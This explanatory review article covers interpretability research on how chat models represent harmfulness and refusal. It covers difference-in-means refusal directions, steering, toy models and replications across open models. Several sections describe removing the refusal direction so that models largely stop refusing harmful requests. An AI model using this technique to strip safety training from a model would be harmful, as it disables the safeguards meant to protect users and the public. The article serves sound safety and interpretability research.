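# Low-dimensional representations of harmfulness and refusal in language models

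## Directions in a model's activations and what they could show

Chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer most requests and refuse some. In both cases, the model turns text into long lists of numbers, changes those lists step by step and turns the result back into text. Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies these numbers to explain what a model does. Since 2024, researchers have run a series of experiments to find out how many of the numbers refusal depends on. A representation is low-dimensional if a few quantities, each a fixed combination of the thousands of numbers inside the model, are enough to describe it.

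### One refused request

Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model that Meta released in 2024, refuses to write a defamatory article claiming that a US president is addicted to heroin. It replies "I cannot create content that defames a U.S. president" and offers other help. This example comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which much of the later work builds on.

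Before the model runs, software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then wraps them in a chat template, made of special tokens that mark who is speaking. The special tokens before the request open the user's turn, and those after it close that turn and open the assistant's. Arditi and colleagues call the second group the post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, so if the model's internal numbers at these tokens differ between two requests, the difference must come from the requests.

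Each token becomes a list of 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, according to Meta's report on the model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). An activation is the list of numbers that the model holds for one token at one layer, and one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at a single token. Neither part overwrites what is there. Each adds its output:

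activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is called the residual stream. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of the request is the first position where the model can use information from the whole request. The post-instruction tokens come between that token and the answer.

After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Llama 3's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot", so here "I" gets a high probability. The software chooses a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Arditi and colleagues use the probability of such opening tokens to make a quick estimate of whether a model will refuse, before it has written anything.

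### How training produces refusals

A model trained only to continue web text does not reliably refuse anything. Developers add refusals through safety fine-tuning, which *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) defines as further training on unsafe prompts paired with refusals or safe answers. For Llama 3, Meta collected adversarial prompts along with borderline prompts, which look similar but deserve a helpful reply, such as a request for ways to "steal the spotlight" from a friend. Annotators wrote responses following one guideline, with a separate guideline for the tone of refusals, and Meta trained the model to imitate these responses. Meta then used direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the better one. Meta tracked both answers that broke its safety policy and refusals of harmless requests,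 known as over-refusal.

Training like this rewards fairly uniform output. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a shortcut by which a model could satisfy it. If the model raises the probability of openings such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", the text that follows will probably be safe. This is a reason to expect refusal to look simple inside a model, even if recognizing harm is complicated.

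*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the older training method as teaching a binary boundary between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse. The newer method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a "safe-completion" that stays general where details would be dangerous, and a refusal that points to alternatives. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A detailed but dangerous answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0 gets a reward of 0, while a refusal with useful alternatives might have helpfulness 0.5 and safety 1, for a reward of 0.5. Findings about plain refusals may not apply to models trained this way.

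### Measuring and moving along a direction

Any one of the 4,096 numbers may mean nothing by itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the residual stream has no preferred axes, so a concept may lie along any direction. A direction is a vector in activation space, and the projection of an activation onto it is a single number that gives how far the activation extends along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that this number measures how strongly a concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, but their survey also lists counterexamples, such as concepts spread over several interacting groups of directions.

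The basic operations fit into a toy case with two numbers per activation. Let two harmless requests give (1, 1) and (3, 1), and two harmful ones (4, 6) and (6, 4). The averages are (2, 1) and (5, 5). The difference in means is the harmful average minus the harmless one:

r = (5, 5) − (2, 1) = (3, 4)

The vector (3, 4) has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so dividing it by 5 gives a vector of length one, u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation x onto u, written x · u, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A new request with activation (6, 3) has the projection 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. The harmless average projects to 2 and the harmful average to 7, so the new request is closer to the harmful average along this direction.

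Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αr

With α = 1, the harmless activation (3, 1) becomes (6, 5) and its projection rises from 2.6 to 7.6. Along this one direction it now looks like a harmful request to every later layer. Removal deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

Removing the component along u from (6, 3) subtracts (3.6, 4.8) and leaves (2.4, −1.8), whose projection onto u is zero. The component perpendicular to u is unchanged. If a behaviour changes after the removal, it depended in some way on the removed component.

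The difference in mean activations between two sets of prompts is easy to compute but much harder to interpret, because it picks up whatever separates the sets, including topic and wording. Researchers call a direction a refusal direction if adding or removing it changes how often the model refuses. A harmfulness direction separates requests that the model treats as harmful from harmless ones, whether or not it refuses them. A well-trained chat model refuses nearly every harmful request, so the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts mixes harmfulness with refusal.

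One way to separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction is to take them from different tokens. *HARC* (2026) uses the same prompts for both, but takes the harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from a post-instruction token. Another way is to compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most models answer too few harmful requests in ordinary conversation to make this comparison.

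A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they contain some piece of information. A linear probe multiplies the activation by learned weights, adds a constant and compares the result with a threshold. In the toy case, a cut-off of 4.5 on the projection, halfway between the two averages, would work without any training.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions point the same way:

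cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if their directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine similarity of 0. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016, positive or negative. A value of 0.3 in that space is therefore nearly twenty times the size expected by chance, even though it corresponds to a wide angle of 73 degrees.

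Effective rank counts how many perpendicular directions a whole set of vectors needs. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, order the directions from largest to smallest and define it as

k = the smallest r for which (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

Here σᵢ² is the squared size along direction i, and τ is a chosen share of the total, such as 95%. If four directions account for 90%, 6%, 3% and 1% of the total, the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 90%, 2 at 95% and 3 at 99%. A low effective rank therefore depends partly on the threshold. It also measures size, not importance, since a direction with 1% of the total could carry a distinction that the model relies on.

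A sparse autoencoder does without labelled sets of prompts. It is a network trained to rewrite each activation h as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

The columns of D are directions, and z lists how strongly each one is present. Training minimises ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the squared error in reconstructing h as Dz plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it most. A direction computed as a difference in means may look like one feature but turn out to be a blend of several.

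### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

When someone calls harmfulness or refusal low-dimensional, they may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim about a direction is a readout claim, that information about harmfulness can be read off along it. An accurate linear probe supports this claim. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, raises the standard objection by asking whether the model itself uses the information that the probe finds. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the label, such as vocabulary typical of harmful prompts. One partial safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with that of the probe trained on the real ones. This helps show that the information is present,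 but not that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models, warns that a part of a model can also influence the output even when a probe reads little from it.

A stronger claim is that the direction controls the behaviour, meaning that changing activations along it changes what the model does. Only an intervention can support this claim. Steering along the direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a refusal, and removing it tests whether refusal needs it. Arditi and colleagues reported a direction that passed both tests in each of thirteen open chat models. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compare readout and control claims by breaking a probe into sparse-autoencoder features, switching off groups of those features, and recording separately whether the probe's reading and the model's answer change.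 Even an intervention with a clear result leaves room for doubt, because adding a vector can disturb several features at once or push the model into a state that no real prompt produces.

The strongest claim is exclusivity, that the model uses only that direction. Showing that the direction controls a behavior does not establish this. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components even when one direction can switch it on and off. To support exclusivity, researchers would have to search for other directions with the same effect and fail to find them. A removal that changes nothing is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

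### Two readings of a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, but left open what it represents. They wrote that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing that people have a word for.

On the few-categories reading, the model sorts many harmful situations into a few abstract categories that govern its behaviour. For example, it would group defamation, fraud and instructions for weapons together as something like "harm to others". On the simple-output reading, only the decision to refuse is low-dimensional, and the processing that leads to it may vary. The model might detect defamation and fraud in ways that have nothing in common except that both lead to refusal.

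A model will have a refusal direction whether a few categories or fifty separate detectors feed into a simple output, so finding one doesn't show which explanation is right. Telling the two apart requires cases where they would lead to different results.

New kinds of harm are one such case. Researchers can find a harmfulness direction using some kinds of harm and test it on a kind they left out. If the few-categories reading is right, the new kind should project strongly onto that direction, even at the last token of the request and even when the model goes on to comply, and steering along the direction should change how the model handles the new kind. If the simple-output reading is right, activations for the old and new kinds need overlap only where a refusal is already forming. Similar activations just before the words "I cannot" are therefore poor evidence for abstract categories, because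 the shared refusal could explain them.

The readings also lead to different predictions about responses other than refusal. A model can respond to danger with a warning, a deliberately general reply, a referral elsewhere or a decision not to run software. It can also classify a request as harmful or harmless when asked. If the direction represents a category of harm that governs behaviour, steering along it should shift all of these responses towards caution. If the direction represents the refusal output, steering should produce stock refusals but have little effect on the other responses, including the model's judgement of whether the request was harmful.

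Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm: they lack current information, they cannot do the task, or the question rests on a false premise. Under the simple-output reading, these refusals should share a direction with refusals of harmful requests, since they end in much the same words. Under the few-categories reading, a signal of harm should appear when the request is harmful but not when a model, for example, lacks today's weather report. Finding the shared direction would mean that the refusal direction is not evidence for such categories, though they could still exist earlier in the model's computation.

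The practical issue is how far safety training reaches. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that developers "can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario". They hypothesize that where training covers too little, a model falls back on habits from its original training text. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic accordingly relies on broad principles that a model can apply to new situations, and keeps fixed rules for some high-stakes cases.

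If a few categories govern a model's behaviour, training that covers them might carry over to situations nobody listed, and a monitor that reads one or two directions might catch harms its designers never thought of. But a category that is too broad would cause over-refusal across many topics, and one that is too narrow would let through every harm outside it. If the model's output is simple but the processing behind it is not, good results on the listed harms would be much weaker evidence about unlisted ones, and developers would have to keep finding and testing new cases.

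## One direction that controls refusal in thirteen chat models

The thirteen-model result grew out of a smaller experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) gave that model 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a …". Half named harmful objects, such as a gun, and half named harmless ones, such as a pie. They then used activation patching, saving activations from the harmful requests and copying some of them into the model while it processed the harmless ones. Attention in each layer is divided among many units called heads. Copying the outputs of only six heads, at twice their normal strength, made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie.

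Each head's output differed between harmful and harmless requests in roughly the same direction. Adding the average of these differences to the residual stream also made the model refuse harmless requests, including one for a smoothie recipe. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested whether other chat models had such a direction.

### The 2024 experiment

The study covered 13 open models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Four were Qwen models, two Yi, two Gemma, three Llama 2 and two Llama 3. The Qwen and Yi developers had taught refusal by fine-tuning on example responses, while Google and Meta had used preference optimisation for Gemma and Llama. A result that held for all 13 would be hard to attribute to one company's training method.

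For each model, the researchers computed a difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. The harmful ones asked for help with acts such as phishing and cheating in online exams. The harmless ones, such as a request for a Memorial Day speech, came from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers used another 32 prompts of each kind to select one vector per model. They then tested it on 100 harmful requests from ten categories, including harassment, malware and privacy, and on another 100 Alpaca instructions. They had not used any of these test prompts to find the vector.

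To steer a model, the researchers added the whole vector at every token, in the layer it came from. This shifts the activations for a harmless request by the average difference between the two training sets. Steering made the models start refusing harmless test instructions, which they had rarely refused before. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a dozen stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This measure is crude, since a response can apologize and then answer the question anyway. The strength of the steering effect also varied a lot between models. The researchers measured the log-odds of a refusal opening (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of any other opening) on the 32 harmless prompts used to choose the vector. The average ranged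 from 0.13 in Llama 3 70B to 7.7 in Llama 3 8B. These values correspond to probabilities of about 53% and 99.95%, so steering made the larger model only slightly more likely to open with a refusal than with anything else.

### Reasons that appear in steered refusals

When a user asks for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally lists benefits such as flexibility and less back pain. With the refusal direction added, it refused on the grounds that the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful" and that some poses strain the body. Its other steered responses were less plausible. It refused to write an essay on lowering the voting age because voting "should not be encouraged or promoted", and it called a list of present continuous verbs illegal and unethical. In the 2023 experiment, Llama 2 had described a teddy bear as a living being and warned against making a quilt for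 a drug lord.

In most of these cases the model described the user's request accurately but said it was dangerous. Arditi and Obeso took this as a sign that the model represents a task separately from its harmfulness. If so, the added vector works like a false signal that the request is harmful, and the later layers produce a refusal and a reason consistent with that signal.

But a vector that only made "I am unable to" more likely could produce much the same text. In the training data, talk of danger, ethics or the law probably follows such an opening more often than anything else. Once the model has written that it can't provide information on yoga, a reason would naturally come next, and physical strain is about the most plausible one.

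One way to separate these explanations is to steer a response that would have been a refusal anyway. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) does this with questions about itself that Gemma 2 9B already refuses to answer. It adds the direction for harmful content in increasing amounts and compares the changes in vocabulary and framing with those caused by random vectors of the same size. The wording shifted but the model refused throughout, so the direction must carry something besides the decision to refuse, at least in this model. However, wording is part of the output, and a change in it doesn't prove that the model's judgement of the request changed.

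The direction doesn't control particular words either. After Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama 3 8B, the model could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when asked.

The direction also seems to affect some responses that aren't refusals. Removing it lowered all thirteen models' scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points (3.2 on average). Scores on other standard tests fell by less than one point on average. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the unmodified Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the modified model suggested reasons for a cover-up. The drop is small, though, and the benchmark covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse. It could mean that the direction represents caution in general, or only that such questions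 partly trigger the usual refusal.

The refusal direction may partly predate refusal training. Arditi and colleagues examined four base models, which had not yet been fine-tuned, and found that activations for harmful requests were similar to the corresponding chat model's refusal direction, while activations for harmless requests were not. They suggested that safety training had connected an existing signal to refusal.

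Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a weaker link in OLMo-3 7B. A direction computed from the same contrast in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. That is above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions had a similarity below 0.07, but it leaves most of the refusal direction unexplained. The two findings may conflict less than they appear to, because two sets of prompts can separate clearly along a direction that overlaps only a little with the main difference between them, if activations vary little along that direction for other reasons.

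Arditi and colleagues drew no firm conclusion from these hints about what the direction means. They described their paper as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how to find such directions.

### One harm detector or fifty

A reader commenting on *Refusal mechanisms* asked why a model would need six heads for this task if one would be enough. The reader suspected that each head might respond to a different subcategory of harm, and that the model combined them. The 2024 experiment can't settle this, as a toy comparison shows.

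Suppose that in two chat models, each activation at the last token before the answer has three numbers. The first two describe the topic of the request, and the model refuses exactly when the third, s, is above 5. Both models refuse requests for fifty kinds of harm, including defamation (kind 1) and fraud (kind 2).

Model A has one general harm detector, g, which equals 1 for any harmful request and 0 for any harmless one:

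s = 10g

Model B has fifty detectors with nothing in common. Detector dᵢ equals 1 for harm of kind i and 0 for everything else:

s = 10(d₁ + d₂ + … + d₅₀)

Now take two harmful requests and two harmless ones on the same topics:

| Request | Activation in both models | Cause in Model A | Cause in Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamatory article about a politician | (3, 1, 10) | g = 1 | d₁ = 1 |
| Fraudulent invoice | (1, 3, 10) | g = 1 | d₂ = 1 |
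| Fair profile of the politician | (3, 1, 0) | g = 0 | all d = 0 |
| Ordinary invoice | (1, 3, 0) | g = 0 | all d = 0 |

In both models the harmful average is (2, 2, 10) and the harmless average is (2, 2, 0), so the difference in means is

r = (2, 2, 10) − (2, 2, 0) = (0, 0, 10)

Steering changes the request for a profile of the politician from (3, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 10), and both models refuse it. Both answer the defamatory request after removal changes it from (3, 1, 10) to (3, 1, 0). Adding smaller multiples of r doesn't distinguish the models either, since both answer a harmless request when 0.4r is added (s = 4) and refuse it when 0.6r is added (s = 6).

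A researcher might instead compare the directions for different kinds of harm. The defamation request minus the fair profile is (0, 0, 10), and so is the fraudulent invoice minus the ordinary one. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 in both models, even though Model B's detectors for defamation and fraud are unrelated. A direction computed from twenty-five kinds of harm would also work perfectly on the other twenty-five in both models.

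All of these measurements come after the addition. In Model B, s = 10 means that some detector responded, but it doesn't identify which one. A single number is enough to decide between refusing and answering, and that number can have many different causes.

The models come apart only if the researcher looks further back or goes beyond the fifty kinds:

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off one detector | It answers all fifty kinds of harmful request | It answers one kind and still refuses forty-nine |
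| Measure activations before the detectors' outputs reach s | One signal for every harm | A different signal for each harm |
| Try a fifty-first kind of harm | It refuses, if g is general enough | It answers, because no detector responds |

The toy makes two assumptions that may not hold in practice. First, its harmful and harmless requests match so closely in topic that the topic numbers cancel, whereas the real training sets came from different collections. Second, its detectors all write to exactly the same direction. If a real model's detectors wrote to slightly different directions, the difference in means would be an average weighted towards the most common kinds of harm in the training set, and steering might produce some refusals more easily than others.

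Each harmful request also sets off only one of Model B's detectors. If a request involved both defamation and fraud, s would be 20 in Model B but still 10 in Model A, so the size of the projection could distinguish Model B from Model A.

The toy's most important simplification is that the only step after s is a comparison with 5. Real models have more layers after the point where the researchers added the vector, and those layers can use it for other purposes, such as choosing what reason to give. The yoga response is a clue about this later processing. It doesn't show which of the two models is right, because fifty separate detectors could also feed a signal that later layers treat as a sign of harm.

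Some evidence from real models resembles Model B. In the 2023 experiment, switching off the six heads did not stop Llama 2 from refusing harmful requests, and Arditi and Obeso concluded that other pathways also lead to refusal. A single direction controls refusal in OLMo-3 7B, but Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal and found that dozens of heads write it together. On a measure of how specifically each head contributes to refusal, the top head accounted for 11.7% of the total, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. The MLPs supplied 38% of the signal.

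However, the 67 heads could all be passing on one harm signal from earlier in the model, as in Model A, so their number doesn't show that the model has many detectors. None of the ten leading heads looked like a clean detector of harm. Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Within a set of directions for moral content, OLMo-3's refusals depended on little beyond a single harm direction, while its moral judgements depended on much more. This favours something like Model A, but about three-quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside that set and could include more specialised detectors.

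### What the result establishes

The 2024 experiment shows that the direction also controls refusal on prompts that weren't used to find it. The harmful test requests came from a different collection, and a vector that had captured only the phrasing of the training requests would have failed on them. The experiment provides weaker evidence that the direction works for new kinds of harm, because hacking, fraud and physical assault appeared in both the training requests and the test categories.

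The result also shows that refusals share a bottleneck. A model may refuse to write a phishing email and a piece of malware for different reasons, but both refusals depend on the same direction at some point before the answer. The toy models also have a bottleneck, since everything passes through s.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied what happens after that point. They found refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B using difference in means and two methods that train the vector directly. The three methods' vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another. They then searched for each vector's circuit, the smallest set of internal connections that reproduced at least 85% of its effect on the output. The difference-in-means vector needed about a tenth of the connections, and the circuits for different vectors overlapped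 by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also worked for the others.

The bottleneck is therefore more definite than any one vector that acts on it, and other researchers have since found several directions that each control refusal. Cheng and colleagues also held attention scores fixed, so that each head drew on the same tokens as before, and the steering effect fell by only 8.83%. The added vector therefore works mainly by changing what the heads pass on, and has little effect on which tokens they draw on. But the search covered only connections from the steering layer onwards. Model A and Model B are identical in that part, so a shared circuit there would be expected under either.

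A single direction also doesn't seem to fully control every kind of refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. In safety refusals, the model refused a harmful request because of its safety training. In instructed refusals, it refused a harmless question, such as one about nuclear fission and fusion, because of an instruction in the prompt to refuse everything. One direction was enough to control the safety refusals, and extra directions added little. That direction did not fully control the instructed refusals, and neither did sets of up to five directions computed from examples of refusing harmless questions.

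This fits poorly with the simplest version of the simple-output reading, which predicts one direction for all refusals. Qwen's instructed refusal begins "I cannot assist with the request", much like a safety refusal. But the prompt may explain the difference. The instruction to refuse stays in the prompt, where the model can attend to it at every token it writes, so the instructed refusal has a source that safety refusals lack.

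### Newer and larger models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not carry over to larger or proprietary models. Later work has repeated it on newer open models, most of them small. Cheng and colleagues used the same method, with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and could both induce and suppress refusal by steering Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Reblitz-Richardson found that one direction controlled refusal in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but only partly in Llama 3.1 8B. Wang and colleagues got a different result on Llama 3.1 8B, but they used different prompts and intervened in different parts of the model, which may explain the difference.

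The clearest exception is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Reblitz-Richardson found no single direction that controlled its refusals while leaving its text coherent, and suggested that the refusal is spread across the written reasoning. GPT-OSS is also a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) did report an effective refusal direction in GPT-OSS-20B and two other mixture-of-experts models. The two studies chose and applied their directions differently, so it isn't clear whether their results conflict or differ only because of the method.

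The largest of the newer models is Qwen3-Next-80B, which has 80 billion parameters and also reasons before answering. *Refusal Steering* (2025) describes a vector for its refusals on sensitive topics. In the best layer, the projection onto the vector had a correlation of 0.835 with a score for how confidently the model refused. The vector's size was spread over many of its entries, which the paper mistakenly treats as evidence against a single direction. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so a single direction can easily have thousands of sizeable entries. A better objection is that the correlation shows only that the projection predicts refusal, not that the vector controls it.

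These studies cover only models with public weights, which researchers need in order to read and change activations. Only the study on Qwen3-Next tests a model with more than 72 billion parameters, the size of the largest model tested in 2024.

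## Harmfulness and refusal measured at two points in the prompt

Chat models refuse nearly every harmful request, so the 2024 experiment couldn't show whether its direction represented harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that models accept and harmless requests that they refuse, and compared the activations at two tokens in the prompt. They concluded that chat models have a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

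### Two tokens and four groups of requests

The two tokens are the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, which ends the prompt. Zhao and colleagues chose them after noticing that models refused harmful requests much less often when the prompt lacked the post-instruction tokens, which are the template tokens that follow the request. This suggested that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

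The researchers sorted plain requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmless and accepted, harmless but refused, and harmful but accepted. Requests that the model handled correctly supplied two reference clusters, one of refused harmful requests and one of accepted harmless requests. The researchers then measured which cluster each mishandled request was closer to:

score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to accepted harmless requests

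The answer depended on the token:

| Mishandled request | Closer cluster at the last token of the request | Closer cluster at the last token of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, and at the end of the template they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens. The last token of the request was the only one where harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused both fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

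Zhao and colleagues raised the objection to their own reading of the template token that the model might still be judging harm there, but incorrectly. If it mistook a harmless request for a harmful one, the activation would move to the harmful cluster and the model would refuse, which is the pattern they observed. Clustering can't rule this out, so they turned to steering.

The last template token carries information about the type of harm as well as the decision to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a linear readout that identifies ten categories of harm from the activation at the last prompt token. Its average AUROC was 0.937. AUROC is the chance that a request in the category scores higher than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. The same readout already reached 0.903 in the first layer, so much of the information probably comes from individual words.

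Activations at the post-instruction tokens still vary along few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that activations at one such token spread over between 8.6 and 14.7 dimensions in four models, compared with more than 33 within the request itself in the three models with a reported value. A dozen dimensions are easily enough to represent ten categories of harm, so the two findings are compatible. Some narrowing is also expected because the template token is the same in every prompt.

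### Two directions that both cause refusal

The harmfulness direction comes from the last token of the request and the refusal direction from the last token of the template. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, an angle of about 84 degrees.

A low cosine similarity between directions from different tokens is weak evidence that they represent separate concepts, because the difference between tokens can itself lower the similarity. Reblitz-Richardson compared the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B and found a similarity of 0.16 when each came from its usual token. The similarity was 0.977 (after rescaling each dimension) when both were computed at the last token of the request, because the two sets of prompts largely overlapped and so gave nearly the same contrast.

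*Decided Upstream, Written Late* avoids part of this problem by comparing directions layer by layer in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model. The 2026 study reports that the change in activations that accompanies refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. The harm direction best separated refused from answered requests at layer 9, while the refusal-related change grew in length from 13.7 at layer 11 to 81.7 at layer 18. This fits the model detecting harm first and producing the refusal later.

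When Zhao and colleagues added either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations for harmless requests, Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 began to refuse them. A higher refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. A refusal signal should cause refusals directly, but a harmfulness signal should also cause them, because the model learned to refuse harmful requests.

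*Knowing without Acting* (2026) tested a direction for recognizing harm on ambiguous requests. Steering along this direction made Qwen2.5 and Mistral treat most of the requests as harmful, and they refused in over 93% of those cases. Llama 3.1 treated 42% of the requests as harmful but rarely refused. In 90.5% of those cases, it answered with a negative interpretation and a warning. At least in Llama 3.1, then, the direction does more than produce refusals.

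### The reply inversion test

To separate recognizing harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues restated each request in the form "User wants to make a cake" and asked the model, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The correct answer for a harmful request was therefore a word that normally opens a helpful reply, while the correct answer for a harmless one resembled a refusal.

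Without steering, the model answers "No" for the cake and "Certainly" for a bomb. The researchers then added one of the directions, or subtracted the harmfulness direction in the case of the bomb. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with these two requests:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
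| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The harmfulness direction makes the model refuse an ordinary request and answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. This is hard to explain as an effect on wording, because a vector that only promoted refusal words would push the model towards "No" in both cases. A signal that the request is harmful would have both effects, but so might a vaguer signal, such as one for danger or alarming subject matter.

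Zhao and colleagues also inferred that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the answer about the cake generally stayed "No". This doesn't follow, since a direction that promotes words like "No" would give the same result whatever the model judged. The bomb example suggests that the refusal direction does promote such words. If the answer reflected only the model's judgement, adding the direction would have made the model judge that making a bomb is harmless.

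A toy calculation shows how much the test leaves open. Let J be the strength of the model's judgement that the request is harmful, and let W be any other preference for the word "Certainly" over "No". The model answers "Certainly" when

S = J + W

is positive. Suppose that J is −2 for the cake and 2 for the bomb, and that W starts at 0. The refusal direction lowers W by 10. It may also leave J alone or raise it by 4, which would make the model judge the cake harmful:

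| Effect of the refusal direction | S for the cake | S for the bomb | Answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| J unchanged | −2 − 10 = −12 | 2 − 10 = −8 | "No" |
| J raised by 4 | 2 − 10 = −8 | 6 − 10 = −4 | "No" |

The answers are the same whether or not the judgement changed. Swapping the meanings of the two words, so that "No" means harmful and "Certainly" means harmless, would help distinguish the two cases. The score then becomes S′ = W − J, and half of S − S′ is J. For the cake, this gives −2 if the judgement stayed the same and 2 if it changed. The researcher would have to compare the probabilities of the two words, because the answer would still be "No" in every case. The calculation also assumes that steering changes W equally in both versions.

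Another solution is to use answers that have nothing to do with refusal, such as letters. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares open-ended and multiple-choice versions of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing the refusal direction barely changed the probability of the correct letter, but made refusal less likely on open-ended questions that the model usually refused. This suggests that the direction has little influence on neutrally worded answers. However, the questions test knowledge, so a model's judgment of harm could change without changing the letter it chooses.

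Moral judgements provide a closer comparison. Reblitz-Richardson measured how accurately models answered forced-choice moral questions before and after removing the refusal direction. Accuracy barely changed in OLMo-3 7B, going from 0.73 to 0.75. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 0.75 to 0.604, while removing random directions left it at about 0.747. The claim that the refusal direction doesn't affect judgement therefore holds up in OLMo-3 but not in Llama 3.1.

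The effect of the harmfulness direction has also been harder to reproduce than the original examples suggest. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inversion test in 2026, steering reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a Llama test that used vectors of matched size and a random direction for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and moved them slightly towards "safe". Only the Qwen result still supports a causal effect.

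*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents 15 combinations of model and concept in which a direction distinguished examples of the concept from other text, but adding it made the model's output show less of the concept. The Llama result may be another such case, so it doesn't show that Llama lacks a harm signal.

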